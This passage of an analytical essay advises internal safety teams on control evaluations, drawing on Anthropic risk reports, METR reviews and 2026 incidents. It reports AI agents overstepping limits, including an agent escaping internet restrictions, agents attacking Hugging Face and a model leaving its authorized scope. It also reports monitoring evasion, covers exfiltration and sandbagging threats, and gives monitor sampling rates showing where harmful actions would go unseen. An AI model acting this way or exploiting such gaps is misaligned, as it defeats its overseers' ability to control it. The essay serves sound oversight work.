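A high miss rate doesn't by itself break the law, because the American laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan. They do require the developer to follow the plan it describes, so the results with the most legal weight are those showing that a company doesn't do what it wrote. For example, if a company wrote in its published framework that it monitors every agent with access to sensitive systems, an inventory showing 18 unmonitored agents on those systems would contradict the framework. A 40% miss rate would contradict it only if the company had promised a lower rate.

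The EU code binds only the companies that signed it, although other developers still have to show that they comply with the Act.

A team should also speak to the lawyers before it searches any real records. A fault planted in a closed copy of the register is only a test, but an inventory might turn up a real incident, and the team would need to know whom to tell and how quickly. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on severity.

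The IAPS guide recommends more reporting than the laws require. It lists control evaluations among the evidence that a developer should report about autonomous AI misbehaviour, alongside agents' permissions, monitoring systems and security tests. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. At a company that adopts the guide, the team's result would supply evidence that the company needs for its reports anyway. The guide excludes errors that a model makes because a task is too hard for it, so the team should report those separately from sabotage and overreach.

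A result that appears only in a risk report may not reach a regulator. Anthropic wrote in February that when requirements such as SB 53's go beyond what the risk report covers, it handles them in separate documents. The team should send its result to the people who write the risk report and the people who write those documents.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in early summer. On 25 June, it corrected the summary in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026), which had called the risk "low". In the risk report of 14 August, Anthropic rated the risk "low".

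Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" rather than "very low" mainly because of the UK AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts, and it acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz describes the higher rating as a precaution against growing uncertainty. He adds that the overall rating couldn't have been lower, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low".

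One test by outsiders helped change a company-wide rating without refuting the company's argument, which should encourage a small team. But a rating can change without a change in policy, and Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

In its August argument, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to work against the company without leaving evidence. It concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It then treats reversible and irreversible harms differently.

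For most reversible harms, Anthropic relies on a model making several attempts, at least one of which a monitor would catch. That requires the attempts to happen where a monitor is looking. Anthropic's monitors check 25% of the impactful actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions it reads, and a model makes five attempts of one action each. The chance of catching at least one is

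$$1-(1-0.25\times0.8)^5 \approx 67\%$$

in the first kind of traffic, and

$$1-(1-0.002\times0.8)^5 \approx 0.8\%$$

in the second. A better monitor would hardly help in the second case, because it would still read almost nothing. A team could therefore challenge this part of the argument without running any attacks, by showing that agents do critical work in the traffic that monitors rarely read.

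Anthropic thinks diffuse sandbagging on safety research is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people might catch it. Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging in time. He is less sure they would catch a model doing worse work because it lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent.

For irreversible harms, Anthropic focuses on self-exfiltration and persistent unauthorized deployments, and argues that it would probably detect and mitigate both. Mowshowitz finds this part weak. He says Anthropic supports it mainly by citing its claim that the eight pathways cover the important risks, and he is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out.

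Anthropic's argument about reversible harms already allows for misses, so it still holds if one planted fault gets past the monitor. But if an agent copies out one dummy weights file and nobody reacts in time, that is a counterexample to the company's argument about irreversible harms. A team that can run only a few trials may therefore learn something decisive from an exfiltration test, as long as real agents could reach the real weights. A few failed exfiltration attempts would not be equally strong reassurance.

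### Where METR found the evidence thinnest

METR has reviewed Anthropic's case for several models, and its objections suggest where a new result could matter most. The table shows METR's significant objections to Anthropic's arguments about each threat. In both reviews, METR also raised minor issues and broader ones, but agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

| Threat | October 2025 review (Claude Opus 4) | March 2026 review (Claude Opus 4.6) |
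|---|---|---|
| Low effort on safety research | None | Relied too much on tests of the model's inclinations |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Unclear how Anthropic judged the difficulty of sabotage | None |
| Code backdoors | None | None |
| Weight exfiltration | None | None |
| Persistent unauthorized deployment | None | None |

Of the four candidates, only sabotage of safety research drew a significant objection of its own, and it did so in both reviews. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided what steps sabotage would require. METR also noted that current models might already be capable of it if a company took no precautions. An experiment with a known answer addresses the objection directly, because it measures how often an agent reverses a result and what steps that requires.

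The March objection is harder for a small team to meet. METR thought Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's inclinations were not sensitive enough to rule out low effort. A control evaluation could make those tests less important by showing that people would notice low effort whatever the model's inclinations. But by the earlier calculation, detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate takes about 770 runs, and an expert may have to judge most of them.

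A blank cell in the table doesn't guarantee lasting endorsement. In April, a month after the second review, Anthropic lowered its own rating of monitoring against weight exfiltration to "weak".

METR also questioned claims that affect every threat. It called itself "uncertain" about only one of Anthropic's main claims, that Opus 4.6 could hardly hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It also had preliminary results suggesting that the older Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was switched off. METR recommended attacking several of Anthropic's review processes to test them, including the review of proposed code changes. A code sabotage evaluation would test that review, so a team at Anthropic could cite an outside reviewer's recommendation when asking for permission to run one.

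Outsiders can't easily do this work with ready-made material. During the 2025 review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of agent transcripts, but decided against it because the behaviours in them didn't closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. An internal team can build attacks to fit its company's monitors.

METR's harshest verdict came in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.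 Replacing the survey would take a capability test, which is a different project from a control evaluation, but the episode suggests that weak evidence for an important claim can draw enough criticism to prompt a revision.

### What the companies' frameworks add

Each company also has its own safety framework, and the framework's wording affects how a team should present a result. The IAPS guide describes the relevant parts of three of these frameworks.

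OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that can withstand both malicious people and misaligned models. A control evaluation for any of the four threats tests whether safeguards can withstand misaligned models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes mitigations for high-stakes internal uses in which a model might well undermine human control, so a team there would first have to argue that the use it tested is high-stakes. An agent that switched off its monitor would be a good example of undermining control, but the framework offers its mitigations only as illustrations, so it may not commit the company to any specific fix.

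At Anthropic, a team would most naturally aim to change a claim or rating in the next risk report. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy lists high-stakes sabotage by models as a threat. But the February 2026 version no longer commits the company to pause development whenever it lacks adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judges it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also notes that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

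The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July provides for external review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request a review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so for the August edition. If no outsider checks a report before publication, an internal team's result may be the only independent test of a claim, and it is also easier for the company to leave that result out.

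A team shouldn't build its whole case on the exact wording of a threshold. Mowshowitz takes these documents seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change or find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous even if it hasn't technically crossed one. If he is right, a recording of an agent disabling the company's monitor may persuade managers more than an argument about definitions.

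The wording of a policy can also change quickly. Axios reported that OpenAI was planning to rewrite its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026), so a team there should check the current version.

### What changed practice in 2026

The largest changes followed incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September, after an agent got past limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause of training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident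 it had additional safeguards in place.

In response to the breaches during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's condition for resuming training would make a control evaluation useful, because someone has to decide whether the new safeguards work. A team with a finished test can supply evidence within days, but one that starts building its test during the pause will probably be too late.

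A test result also seems to have stopped a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This is the clearest case of managers acting on an evaluation of overreach, the most common behaviour in the incident record. The public account doesn't include the size of the team that ran the tests.

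The closest case to a small control evaluation is the METR researcher's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic later patched some of the weaknesses the attack exposed. The researcher had Anthropic's cooperation and access to its internal systems, which a team with little backing might lack. Managers also had a possible reason to discount the findings, since METR (2026) acknowledged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Even so, the team should report specific vulnerabilities along with the miss rate, because engineers can't tell from the rate alone what to patch.

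Simply asking a lab for evidence has led it to revise a report. During METR's 2025 review, Anthropic first reported that training had put negligible pressure on what Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Anthropic may have expanded its monitoring for a similar reason. In March, METR recommended that the company monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its coding agent, up from 10%. By August, one of Anthropic's monitors covered about half of the text from agent tools, and another covered all the reasoning from common tools. The March and August figures don't measure the same thing, and Anthropic may have planned the expansion anyway.

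Small internal teams are absent from this record, which is weak evidence that they have no influence. A company has to explain a pause that reporters already know about, but it has little reason to publicise that an engineer tightened a permission after reading a colleague's memo.

### A simple value calculation

A team can compare two targets by multiplying three rough estimates:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{finish}) \times P(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{finish}) \times \text{risk removed}$$

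The last term is how much risk the changed decision would remove, on any scale that is the same for both targets. With invented numbers:

| Target | Chance of finishing | Chance of changing a decision | Risk removed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Harder | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.30 |

The harder target comes out ahead, even though the team would probably never finish the test. It would fall behind if the team's chance of finishing were below 0.24, or if the harder target's fix would remove less than four times as much risk as the easier target's fix, rather than the assumed five times. Nobody can estimate relative risk that precisely, so a lead this small shouldn't settle the choice.

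The chance of changing a decision is easier to improve. Before building anything, the team can ask the person who owns the safeguard what they would do if the test produced a particular result. Suppose the register's owner agrees to require human approval if the monitor misses more than 20% of planted faults, and that agreement raises the chance of a change from 0.3 to 0.5. The easier target's value rises to 0.40, and the conversation may have taken half an hour. If the owner can't think of any result that would lead to a change, the team learns that before spending weeks on the test.

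### When a good score loosens safeguards

A reassuring result might make the company less safe. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 faults planted in the register, a manager who remembers only the score may cite it as a reason to let agents change the login service without human approval, even though the team never tested the monitor on that service.

The calculation can include this. Suppose the easier test has an even chance of producing a bad score, and managers fix the problem 60% of the time when it does. That gives the 0.3 in the table. Suppose also that after a good score there is a 20% chance that they relax some other safeguard, which adds half as much risk as the fix would have removed. The value becomes

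$$0.8 \times (0.5\times0.6\times1 - 0.5\times0.2\times0.5) = 0.20$$

The test is still worth running, though less so than before. If managers were certain to relax a safeguard after a good score, and this added as much risk as the fix would have removed, the test's value would be −0.16 and the team would do better not to run it.

Even careful companies can overstate what a test covered. In its April risk update, Anthropic corrected a claim about an attack exercise that had tested only one component of its monitoring.

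A team can make such mistakes less likely by agreeing on the wording of its conclusion before it knows the score. For the register, it might write that the monitor caught a certain number of faults planted by a named model, that the result lapses when the company changes the model or the monitor, and that it is not evidence about any other software. The team should also ask managers to agree that anyone who wants to relax a safeguard must first test that safeguard. If managers refuse and are already looking for a reason to remove human approval, the team should choose a test whose good score would be harder to use as that reason. An inventory of running agents is one option, because having a complete list is not a reason to supervise the agents on it less.
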